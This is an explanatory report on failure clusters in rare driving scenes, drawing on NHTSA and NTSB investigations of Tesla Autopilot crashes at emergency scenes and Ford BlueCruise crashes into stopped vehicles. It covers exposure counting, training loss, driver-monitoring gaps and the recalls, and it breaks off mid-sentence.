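# Systematic failure clusters in rare but safety-critical scenes

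## What a failure cluster is and why rarity produces one

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, counted sixteen crashes between January 2018 and January 2022 in which Tesla cars with Autopilot switched on hit fire engines, police cars or road-maintenance trucks at work on American motorways (*Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, 2022). Crashes like these form a failure cluster, a set of failures in one kind of scene where the system fails far more often than average. Clusters also occur in software that reads medical images and in chatbots built on language models. They matter for safety because a system with an excellent overall record can still be dangerous in one recognisable situation.

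A scene class is the kind of scene that the failures share, defined by features a person can name, such as a stopped school bus with its stop arm out. Exposure is how often a system meets the scene class, counted in encounters, miles or queries. A number of similar crashes proves little without a measure of exposure. Sixteen collisions would be a much higher failure rate if Teslas passed ten thousand emergency scenes in those years than if they passed fifty million. Failures are usually easier to count than exposure, because a car that passes a fire engine safely leaves no crash report.

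A hypothetical example shows how a failure cluster differs from scattered errors. Systems A and B each meet a million situations, of which 100 are emergency scenes, and each fails 100 times. System A's failures are random, so the expected number in emergency scenes is 0.01, and A will very probably get through all 100 scenes. System B fails in half of the 100 emergency scenes and in 50 of the 999,900 other situations. Both systems have a failure rate of one in 10,000, so an overall score would not distinguish them. But anyone who knows B's pattern can predict where it is likely to fail, and can keep it out of those situations or try to repair it.

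In machine learning, a slice is a subset of data whose members share a meaningful trait. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a study of ways to find weak slices automatically, names three common reasons why a model does badly on one: the slice is rare in the training data, the model relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but is missing from the slice, or the slice's training labels are often wrong. For driving, rarity may well be the main cause. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) traces the safety problem in autonomous driving to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the enormous variety of driving environments.

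### How a driving system works

In *WOD-E2E*, a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the traditional design as splitting driving into three tasks: perception, prediction and planning. Perception uses sensor readings to work out which objects are around the car, where they are and how fast they are moving. Prediction estimates what each object will do over the next few seconds. Planning then chooses a path and a speed.

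When a fire engine is parked across a motorway lane, perception has to register a large vehicle in the lane, prediction has to expect it to stay there, and planning has to brake or change lanes in time. A mistake in any of these tasks can cause the same collision, so the collision alone rarely shows which task failed. Some newer systems are "end-to-end", meaning they map raw sensor data directly to driving actions. Xu and colleagues consider systems with separate modules for these tasks easier to interpret and debug, which suggests that the cause of a cluster will be harder to trace in an end-to-end system.

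Liu and Feng explain that rarity causes trouble in perception, prediction and planning. Perception must avoid missed detections (failing to react to a real hazard) without producing many false alarms (reacting to a hazard that isn't there), because a car that keeps braking for no reason is barely usable. Prediction must estimate the probability of dangerous manoeuvres, which may be one in a million, so even a tiny absolute error is proportionally enormous. A planner that learns by imitating human drivers has few or no recordings of emergencies to learn from.

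How much a software failure matters depends on who is in charge of the car. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Most of the cases below involve one of two:

- Driver assistance (Level 2) steers and controls speed while a human driver must supervise at all times. Autopilot belongs here. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* puts the driver's part as "you drive, you monitor".
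- An automated driving system (Level 4) drives without a human driver within set areas and conditions, as robotaxis do.

The level describes the feature in use, and the same car may offer features at several levels. It also describes the role the design assigns to the human, regardless of what the human does, so under SAE's definitions a driver who has stopped watching the road is still the driver. NHTSA states that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention.

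A crash at Level 2 usually requires both a software failure and a driver who doesn't step in, whereas a robotaxi has no driver to step in. Attentive Level 2 drivers prevent many crashes, and those interventions seldom reach a crash database, so the recorded crashes probably understate how often the software fails in the scene.

### Why training on average error neglects a rare class

A learned system gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters step by step to reduce the loss, a numerical penalty for errors, averaged over many examples. Sort the examples into scene classes and the average becomes a weighted sum:

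average loss = Σ (share of class *k*) × (average loss within class *k*)

The gradient, which sets the direction of each adjustment, is the same kind of sum. Each class therefore influences the parameters in proportion to its share of the data. The number of people a mistake would kill has no effect unless someone includes it in the loss.

Suppose emergency scenes with a parked fire engine make up 1 in 100,000 scenes, and retraining cuts the error on them from 50% to 5%. Anyone standing behind the fire engine is much safer, but the average error falls by only 0.45 × 0.00001, or 4.5 parts in a million. Reducing the error on all other scenes from 1% to 0.99955% would achieve the same gain. An engineer who chooses between these two versions by overall score therefore has no reason to prefer the one that removes nine-tenths of the failures at emergency scenes.

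A share that small is realistic. Xu and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs for unusual and challenging situations. Their automatic filter selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. That 0.03% covers construction zones, stray animals, furniture on the road, special vehicles and everything else, so any one type of scene makes up only part of it. The figure depends on Waymo's own rules for what counts as challenging, so it is a rough guide to natural frequency. Pooling data from many sources does not necessarily help. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), researchers merged 14 widely used driving datasets into a collection on the order of a million items. Police officers were still among the objects with extremely low counts, and the researchers had to add Waymo's collection of rare scenes to get enough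 material.

Much of the research on rare classes deals with milder imbalances than those in safety-critical driving. Eyuboglu and colleagues built rare slices that made up between 1% and 10% of a category. Liu and Feng put the typical imbalance in image studies at about 100 to 1, and in safety-critical driving at perhaps a million to 1.

Noise makes the problem worse, because training estimates the average at each step from a small batch of examples. With batches of 1,000, a class that makes up 1 in 100,000 examples appears about once every 100 steps, and the 99 steps in between can undo what that example contributed.

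Liu and Feng state this as a theorem. They divide all events into ordinary and critical ones and assume that the ordinary ones contribute nothing, on average, to the gradient that would make the system safer. An estimate that uses every event then has the same expected value as one that sets the ordinary events to zero, but its variance is at least 1/ρ times as large, where ρ is the share of critical events. This bound holds if the size of an individual contribution does not depend on which kind of event it comes from. Variance shrinks in proportion to the number of samples, so if one event in a million is critical, the estimate from all events needs at least a million times as much data to be as precise as the other.

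The assumption about ordinary events is strong, because everyday driving does teach a network what large vehicles look like and how braking works, and some of that should carry over to a fire engine. Liu and Feng point out that people usually train for less than 100 hours before they drive alone, and people cope with plenty of scenes they have never met. Rarity alone is therefore probably not enough to produce a failure cluster. The worst case is a rare class for which the common examples teach the wrong response. On a motorway, for example, nearly every vehicle ahead is moving and following it is nearly always right, which can teach a network the wrong response to a stationary one.

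One remedy is to weight the loss. If an error at an emergency scene counts 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one, a class with a share of 1 in 100,000 carries about a tenth as much total weight as all ordinary driving. Liu and Feng propose training only on critical events, and they warn that crashes would not be enough, because the system also needs near misses in which it did the right thing. Both methods require a person, or a filter that a person designed, to identify the dangerous class beforehand, so they do little for a scene class that nobody has thought of.

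### Why the failure repeats

A weak spot exists because training neglected the scene, and it becomes a cluster because many copies of the system share it. Every car on the same software release has the same flaw, as does every chat session with the same version of a language model, so the failure recurs wherever the scene does.

Human drivers err more independently than cars running the same software, and comparing average crash counts understates the difference. If 1,000 human drivers each come upon a parked fire engine, and each has a separate 1% chance of failing to react, about ten will crash, and the number will usually lie between four and sixteen. If 1,000 cars run identical software, and there is a 1% chance that this software contains a flaw that makes it fail at every such scene, the expected number of crashes is also ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

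In practice, a flaw tends to raise the failure rate without making failure certain, because light, speed and distance vary from one encounter to the next and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Human errors are not fully independent either, since alcohol, fatigue and badly designed junctions affect many people in the same way. Still, the effect of a shared design is visible in real crashes. When NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation, it reported in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) that it had seen the same pattern of crashes "across all Tesla models and hardware versions", in a population of 2,031,220 cars. Part of that pattern was weak protection against inattentive drivers, a design choice that the cars shared just as they would share a perception error.

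A scene that is rare for one car can be frequent across a fleet. If it makes up 1 in 100,000 encounters, a particular car may never meet it, but a fleet with ten million encounters a day will meet it about 100 times daily. Because the vehicles share the same software, one good update can fix them all at once, and a bad update can spread just as fast. Human drivers have no equivalent to these updates.

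### Who investigates in the United States

Most of the driving cases come from the files of two federal bodies. One, NHTSA, regulates vehicle safety and can force a recall. Its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how staff collect complaints from drivers, reports from manufacturers, news stories and other material, then rank possible defects by severity and by frequency, expressed as a normalised rate. Staff group incidents that appear to share a "common fault condition", meaning the same or a similar part, failure mode and set of conditions leading to the failure.

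That is close to the definition of a failure cluster, but the wording best fits broken parts. A learned system can cause a crash even when every component works. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a hazard that comes from the limits of a system working as designed.

NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* states that no fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. Formal investigations are uncommon, mainly because manufacturers often agree to a recall beforehand. In 2019, the agency received 75,267 complaints and needed only 88 formal investigations. A formal case can pass through four stages.

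| Stage | What happens | NHTSA's target |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | Investigators request technical documents and incident records from the manufacturer and assess the risk | 8 months |
| Engineering analysis | Investigators gather more data, and may test vehicles and question other manufacturers | 18 months |
| Recall | The manufacturer notifies owners and provides a free remedy | None |
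| Recall query | NHTSA examines whether the recall repair worked | 8 months |

Manufacturers usually file a recall themselves before NHTSA makes a formal finding. If a manufacturer refuses, the agency can request a recall and eventually order one, which the Department of Justice can go to court to enforce. The Tesla case went through all four stages, with a preliminary evaluation in August 2021, an engineering analysis in June 2022, a recall in December 2023 and a recall query in April 2024.

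The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in every mode of transport, including selected road crashes. NTSB's *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck* covers one of these, a Tesla's collision with a fire truck in Culver City, California, in January 2018. The board determines the probable cause and issues safety recommendations, 131 of them in 2025 according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. It can only recommend changes because it has no authority to regulate or to start enforcement action, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025).

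As an agency of the Department of Transportation, NHTSA must answer each NTSB recommendation addressed to it within 90 days, but neither it nor a carmaker has to comply. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* reported in 2016 that about 82% of the board's recommendations, across all modes of transport, had led to improvements acceptable to the board.

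## Tesla Autopilot at emergency scenes

### The Culver City crash

The earliest of the sixteen crashes happened at about 8:40 a.m. on 22 January 2018, on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire truck responding to an accident on the opposite carriageway stood diagonally across the carpool lane with its emergency lights flashing. A 2014 Tesla Model S with Autopilot on drove into the back of it at about 31 mph. No one was in the truck, and the Tesla driver reported no injuries.

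Autopilot combines two functions. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver has chosen, unless it detects a slower vehicle ahead, in which case it keeps a set time gap behind that vehicle. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. The driver had set the speed to 80 mph on a road with a limit of 65, but heavy traffic was holding the car far below that. Investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data in NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019):

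- From 7 to 4 seconds before impact, the Tesla followed a large SUV or pickup at 21 mph. The gap shrank from 148 to 108 feet as the vehicle ahead slowed.
- Between 4 and 3 seconds before impact, that vehicle moved into the next lane to go round the fire truck.
- With nothing left to follow, the cruise control accelerated towards 80 mph.
- At 0.49 seconds before impact, the system detected a stationary object and sounded a collision warning. The automatic emergency brake never activated.

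At that speed a car travels about 7 metres in half a second, and it needs roughly twice that distance to stop even under hard braking, so the warning came too late to help. There was still room to stop three seconds earlier, because the Tesla covered about 35 metres after the lane ahead cleared and an alert driver could have stopped it in about 25.

NTSB found no anomalies in the car's powertrain, steering, brakes or suspension, which makes the crash a clear example of functional insufficiency. Tesla told the investigators that the emergency brake acts only when radar and camera agree, and that an unusual vehicle shape can delay or prevent that agreement. The owner's manual described nearly the same scene, warning that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph and when the vehicle being followed moves out of the way.

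NHTSA had tested Autopilot after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, in which a Tesla drove under a tractor-trailer crossing its path. In those tests the system "avoided crashes for the majority of rear-end scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. safety board opens investigation into second Tesla Autopilot crash* (2018). The Culver City crash was also a rear-end collision, but the obstacle was stationary and came into view late.

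The driver was having coffee and a bagel. He noticed the vehicle ahead change lanes and never saw the fire truck. Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 78 seconds of that time. It detected no hands at all in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds, yet it gave no warning in that period, because below 25 mph the software waited ten minutes before reminding the driver. (Tesla later cut the wait to two minutes.)

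The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, a system design that let him disengage from driving, and his use of the system contrary to Tesla's guidance. Tesla responded that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance" and that the car repeatedly reminds them to pay attention (Fortune, 2019).

### Which crashes belong to the cluster

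In August 2021, NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE21-020 after identifying eleven crashes at emergency scenes, with 17 injuries and one death. Most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes marked by flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. The file listed no complaints from owners.

The count was sixteen when NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022. Investigators had added six crashes and removed one:

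- Three of the additions, in Orlando, Petaluma and Desert Center, happened after the investigation opened.
- Two from early 2021, in Belmont and Mount Pleasant, came from Tesla's answer to a request for information.
- One from November 2020, in Texas, reached the agency only in March 2022, through its compulsory crash-reporting scheme.
- The crash removed was in Laguna Beach, California, in May 2018. The vehicle that the Tesla struck there was parked out of traffic with no lights on.

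Some of the new crashes involved crash attenuator trucks, which carry a large cushion at the rear to shield road workers and don't belong to emergency services. The agency included these trucks but dropped the Laguna Beach crash, which had started out on a list of first-responder scenes, though it kept that crash in its broader review. Both changes shifted the definition towards what an approaching car would encounter (a working vehicle in or beside traffic, usually with warning lights or signs) and away from who owned the vehicle.

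Including the Laguna Beach case would barely change the total number of cases, but it would greatly increase the exposure count. A failure rate for working emergency scenes needs a count of the working scenes that Teslas passed. If Laguna Beach were included, that count would also have to cover every unlit police car they passed at the kerb, and the rate would look much lower.

Defining the cluster after the crashes have happened also risks mistaking a pattern of use for a weakness in the system. All sixteen crashes took place on controlled-access highways, which traffic can enter and leave only by ramps. Tesla intended Autosteer for such roads, so the shared trait may only reflect where people switched it on.

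In crashes with video, NHTSA found that the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds before impact. At 65 mph a car covers about 230 metres in that time, roughly twice what an alert driver needs to stop. Collision warnings sounded in most of the crashes, but only immediately before impact. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before the first impact.

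Given that last figure, counting only crashes with Autopilot on at the moment of impact could miss many that involved the system. In its later requests to Tesla, the agency therefore asked about every crash in which Autopilot had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

Data on the drivers' behaviour survived for eleven of the sixteen crashes. None of those drivers took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. All eleven cars recorded hands on the wheel, unlike at Culver City. Nine had shown no attention alert until the final minute before impact, and four had shown none during the final period of Autopilot use. Most of these drivers were complying with the monitoring system and still did not react to a vehicle in plain view.

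### From emergency vehicles to anything in the path

NHTSA also examined 191 Autopilot crashes of all kinds in detail. It excluded 85 because of outside factors or insufficient information. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was a driver who did not intervene or did so ineffectively. In about a quarter, it was the use of Autopilot in conditions that the owner's manual warned about, such as rain, ice or roads with junctions.

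The final review was much larger. It covered 956 crashes reported up to August 2023, which NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) breaks down by type. The agency excluded 489 of them, mostly because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was inconclusive or Autopilot had not been fully on. The 489 also include 75 crashes with a test version of Tesla's newer software, Full Self-Driving. That left 467 crashes in three groups:

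- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path.
- In 145, the car lost grip on a wet or slippery road.
- In 111, the driver turned off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on, and the car drifted out of its lane.

All 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people, were in the frontal group. NHTSA had enough data on 109 frontal crashes to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact.

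| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 incidents, the driver had at least five seconds before impact. The Culver City crash, where the fire truck came into view three to four seconds before impact, would fall in the third row. Drivers braked less than a second before the crash, or not at all, in 82% of the 135 incidents for which the agency could identify their response.

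The frontal group also includes crashes that didn't happen at emergency scenes. In Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, and someone died. In North Carolina that March, another Model Y struck a child who was getting off a school bus. In both cases, NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

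The investigation's title changed accordingly, from "Autopilot & First Responder Scenes" to "Autopilot System Driver Controls". The investigation grew from 765,000 cars to more than two million.

The original sixteen crashes are less than a tenth of the 211, which leaves open whether Autopilot failed more often at emergency scenes than at other obstacles. It may have failed about equally often at many kinds of obstacle, and the emergency scenes may have attracted attention because police were already present and crashes into fire engines make the news. To tell which, the agency would have needed a count of how many obstacles of each kind Teslas met, which it did not have.

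### Failed detection or failed supervision

One explanation for these crashes is that the driving software failed, since a system that detected a fire engine 200 metres away and identified it as stationary would have slowed down whatever the driver was doing. The other is that everybody knew the software had limits, and drivers had stopped doing their job of compensating for them.

At Level 2 both have to go wrong. The expected number of crashes in a scene class is

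encounters × P(software fails) × P(driver fails, given that the software has failed)

The two probabilities are linked, because people stop watching a system that rarely requires intervention. Suppose the software fails at one emergency scene in 100 and the driver misses one failure in 10, which gives one crash per 1,000 scenes. An update then makes the software fail a tenth as often, but drivers come to trust it so much that they miss half of its failures. The result is one crash per 2,000 scenes, so a tenfold improvement in the software only halves the crashes. These figures are invented, but they show how the supervising driver can become part of the failure cluster. When the system works reliably everywhere else, drivers are less likely to catch its failure at an emergency scene.

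NHTSA based its finding mainly on driver supervision. When it closed the engineering analysis in April 2024, it concluded that Tesla had paired a "weak driver engagement system" with permissive operating capabilities. This left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Foreseeability matters legally because the agency had stated in 2022 that misuse by a driver does not rule out a defect, particularly when the design makes that misuse predictable.

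The high share of drivers who braked late is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because drivers who brake in time seldom appear in crash data. Almost any collection of Level 2 crashes will therefore consist largely of inattentive drivers, even if inattention is rare. Two other pieces of evidence are stronger.

Many of the drivers passed the car's own attention checks, which suggests that the checks are inadequate. The board had concluded after the Williston crash that steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, made the same point to Krisher (2022) in *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious*. He added that a driver who is thinking about something else can pass even a check that uses cameras to track the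 eyes.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other carmakers and found Tesla to be "an industry outlier". When a driver nudged the wheel in a Tesla, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The rival systems that the agency tested let the driver steer briefly and then resumed by themselves. The agency thought that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much, while competitors used words like "assist".

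Tesla has consistently treated the problem as driver misuse. Its recall filing conceded only that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. Krisher reported that in 2020 the NTSB blamed Tesla and lax regulation by NHTSA, as well as the drivers, for two collisions with crossing tractor-trailers.

The supervision account is well supported, but it does not show that the detection was good enough. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Krisher (2024), in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*, that no monitoring technology can make a driver pay attention. If she is right, much of the remaining risk can be removed only by better detection or by limits on where the system works.

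Better detection tends to bring more false alarms, so designers have often made driver-assistance systems ignore stationary objects. Tesla drivers also complained about needless braking, and NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022. The agency closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). On that evidence, missed detections have been much more dangerous than false alarms.

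### Would human drivers have done better?

The published investigation files cannot show that drivers with Autopilot are more dangerous at emergency scenes than drivers without it. The files contain no crash rate for ordinary drivers there and no count of the scenes that Teslas passed safely. People without any driver assistance also hit parked emergency vehicles, and sixteen crashes in four years is a small number for 830,000 cars.

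A fair comparison would count crashes per emergency scene passed, with Autopilot on and off, in the same car models, on the same kinds of road and at the same hours. It would compare drivers using Autopilot with drivers alone, since Level 2 software is not supposed to drive by itself. Average crash rates per mile do not meet these conditions. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a system used mostly on motorways will look safe whether or not it helps.

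Crash rates are also comparable only if they define a crash the same way. Tesla's published rates typically count only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. Comparing Tesla's figure with a national count of police-reported crashes would make an equally safe car look more than five times safer. Tesla also misses some crashes because of gaps in its telemetry. In a 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office questioned the data behind Tesla's safety claims, including a claim of "85% less crashes" that rests on a revised company method.

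NHTSA applied a different test by asking whether an attentive driver would have avoided each crash. This suits a product that depends on an attentive driver, and it needs no exposure data. But it is stricter than comparing Autopilot with real motorists, who are sometimes distracted. Tesla's claim about average safety and the agency's finding of a defect could both be true, because safety can improve on average while one kind of scene becomes more dangerous.

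### The repairs

Tesla's first fix addressed the cluster as narrowly defined. In autumn 2021, soon after the investigation opened, the company sent out an online update to improve detection of emergency vehicle lights in low light. That October, NHTSA demanded information about the update and, as Krisher reported, asked why Tesla had not issued a recall.

The update could at best have covered part of the problem, since the Culver City crash happened in the morning and a tractor-trailer crossing the road has no flashing lights to detect. Researchers have since tested whether such lights help or hinder a camera, as the next section describes. The list of sixteen includes one crash after that autumn, at Desert Center in January 2022. That crash is little evidence for or against the update, because nobody has published how many emergency scenes the updated cars passed.

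The second repair was recall 23V838, which Tesla filed on 12 December 2023 for 2,031,220 cars and delivered as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the update's five parts.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't realise that Autosteer has switched off | An optional setting in which steering by hand also cancels the cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably |
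| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stop paying attention later on | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs |
| Alerts are easy to overlook | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y |

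Every part of the recall concerned the driver rather than the car's ability to detect a stationary vehicle. The recall was therefore based entirely on the explanation that drivers were not supervising Autopilot adequately, and its success depended on whether the new warnings changed their behavior.

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the engineering analysis, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the remedy worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) gives the reasons. Cars with the remedy installed had been in 20 further crashes, nine of them frontal, though no injuries were reported. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency's engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The first part of the remedy was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who turned it on could easily turn it off again.

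Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in high-speed turn lanes, and the agency wanted to know why these were not part of the recall. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that Tesla had done as little as it thought the agency would accept.

The test results and the optional setting are good reasons for doubt, but the 20 crashes are harder to interpret. NHTSA's supplementary review had found 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. Twenty in the four and a half months after the recall is between four and five a month, which looks like a large improvement. But the later count was preliminary, reports arrive late, and many cars received the remedy only partway through the period. NHTSA asked Tesla for data that would help settle this, including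 weekly Autopilot mileage, separately for cars with and without the remedy.

### The position in late 2026

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars had the remedy installed by the end of 2025. NHTSA has not yet officially decided whether the remedy works. Its recall query has been open for more than 31 months, compared with a target of eight, and the agency appears to have published no closing report by early December 2026.

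Even a favourable answer to the recall query would not apply to Tesla's newer software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is also a Level 2 system but which NHTSA excluded from the query. Two other investigations cover it. The one most similar to the Autopilot case concerns fog, glare and other conditions that impair the view of the road. NHTSA made it an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, under the title *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

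The software relies entirely on cameras, so NHTSA (2026) is examining whether it can detect that its view has deteriorated and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". Newsday reported that the agency was looking at nine crashes in which the alert did not come quickly enough, and that the case could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla has already modified the software to deal with poor visibility, but CBT News reported that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. Much as at Culver City, the software does not detect the hazard and the driver learns of the problem too late.

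The other investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, covers about 2.88 million cars and concerns traffic violations such as driving through red lights (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). Here the agency is also asking about the driver's role. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) covers whether the car adequately warns of what it is about to do.

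*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported another fatal crash in October 2026, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more from federal filings a month later. Redactions in the federal records make it hard for anyone outside Tesla and the agency to tell whether these crashes happened in the same kind of scene as one another or as the earlier ones.

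## Stopped vehicles on highways: Ford BlueCruise and controlled experiments

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es drove into stopped vehicles at more than 70 mph, eight days apart, and three people died. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets the driver take their hands off the wheel. Ford had already built in two safeguards that the NTSB had urged on other manufacturers after earlier crashes. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and the software allows hands-free driving only on highways that Ford has mapped and approved. The crashes are therefore a test of how far better supervision can make up for weak detection.

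### San Antonio and Philadelphia

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) reconstructs both collisions, mostly from data stored in the cars.

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
| Ford's speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
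| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Lighting | Night, with street lamps covering all lanes | Night, with little direct light at the spot |
| Longest possible view of the stopped car | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Braking or steering by driver or system | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

In San Antonio, a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10. Investigators never found out why, though its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit. At least some of its rear lights were probably on. A driver ahead of the Ford saw the Honda late and changed lanes quickly to get past. The Ford driver, following directions to a charging station, told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all".

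In Philadelphia, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around them, which gave the Ford driver less time to see the Elantra. The Ford then hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Two men died, one who was standing beside the cars and one who was getting out of his car. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08.

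### How both drivers satisfied the camera

BlueCruise warns a driver who looks away from the road for five continuous seconds. The San Antonio driver received such warnings 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked mostly at the central screen and glanced at the road three times, for one second in total. But a glance of 0.2 seconds restarts the five-second timer, so the system rated him attentive until impact. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

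Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, already had a stricter rule. It expects a warning once a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. Under that rule, the car in San Antonio would probably have given another warning.

According to the car's data, the Philadelphia driver's eyes pointed forwards throughout the last five seconds before the crash. A cabin camera image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. To test how the system would classify this, investigators put a volunteer in a parked Mach-E, matched his posture to hers and asked him to look at several marked points. The system correctly recorded that he was looking at the instruments when he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there, but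 it recorded that he was watching the road when he looked at a phone held in the same place, whether upright or sideways.

In the test, a driver could read a phone placed between the top of the wheel and the windscreen without getting a warning. The camera sits on the steering column and points up at the driver's face, so it can't see that area. The test used one volunteer in one car, so it doesn't measure how often drivers do this.

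### Why the cruise control ignores a stopped car

Two functions in the Ford could have braked without the driver. One was adaptive cruise control, which BlueCruise uses to manage speed. The other was automatic emergency braking, a separate function that acts only when a collision is close.

The cruise control could not have helped, because both Fords were travelling well above the speed at which it stops responding to stationary objects. According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), Ford designed it "to inhibit any response to reported stationary objects" at 62 mph or more, because the sensors often falsely detect stationary objects at long range. The NTSB puts the limit at 65 mph.

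The restriction applies only to vehicles that the sensors have never detected moving. If the car ahead brakes to a halt while the Ford is following it, the system keeps treating it as a vehicle, but it does not respond to a car that stopped before the Ford arrived. The scene class is therefore narrower than "stopped vehicles". Drivers are unlikely to discover this from experience, because the system copes well with most of the stopped cars they see, such as those in a queue. Ford's manual doesn't mention the speed limit on this function, whereas Tesla's manual included a warning about nearly the same situation.

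Radar has difficulty distinguishing a stopped car from other stationary objects. It measures distance by timing the echo of its radio waves, and closing speed by the change in the echo's frequency. A moving car stands out because its closing speed differs from that of everything fixed to the ground. From a Ford travelling at 72 mph, a stopped car approaches at 72 mph, and so do road signs, bridges and crash barriers. The radar can then distinguish them only by position. At 150 metres, an error of one degree in angle becomes a sideways error of 2.6 metres, which can place a roadside sign in the lane.

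Software can recognise the back of a car in a camera image and identify its lane, but an ordinary camera doesn't measure distance or speed directly. Software estimates them from the size of the car's image and how fast it grows. Suppose a camera spreads 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view. A stopped car 150 metres ahead is then about 18 pixels wide, and after one second of approach at 72 mph it is about 22 pixels wide. The software has to use those few pixels to distinguish a stationary car from a slow one. At night, little more than a pair of lights may be visible.

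Higher speed makes this worse because the decision to brake has to come earlier. Cruise control is meant to brake gently. At 3 metres per second squared, roughly a third of the deceleration in an emergency stop, a car needs about 68 metres to stop from 45 mph and 175 metres from 72 mph. Emergency braking can wait until the object is much closer, which is one reason Ford left it active at all speeds.

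Emergency braking still did nothing in either crash. It relies on a combined signal from radar and camera, with a confidence score from 0 to 5, and brakes only at 5. The Philadelphia car saved a record of its last two seconds:

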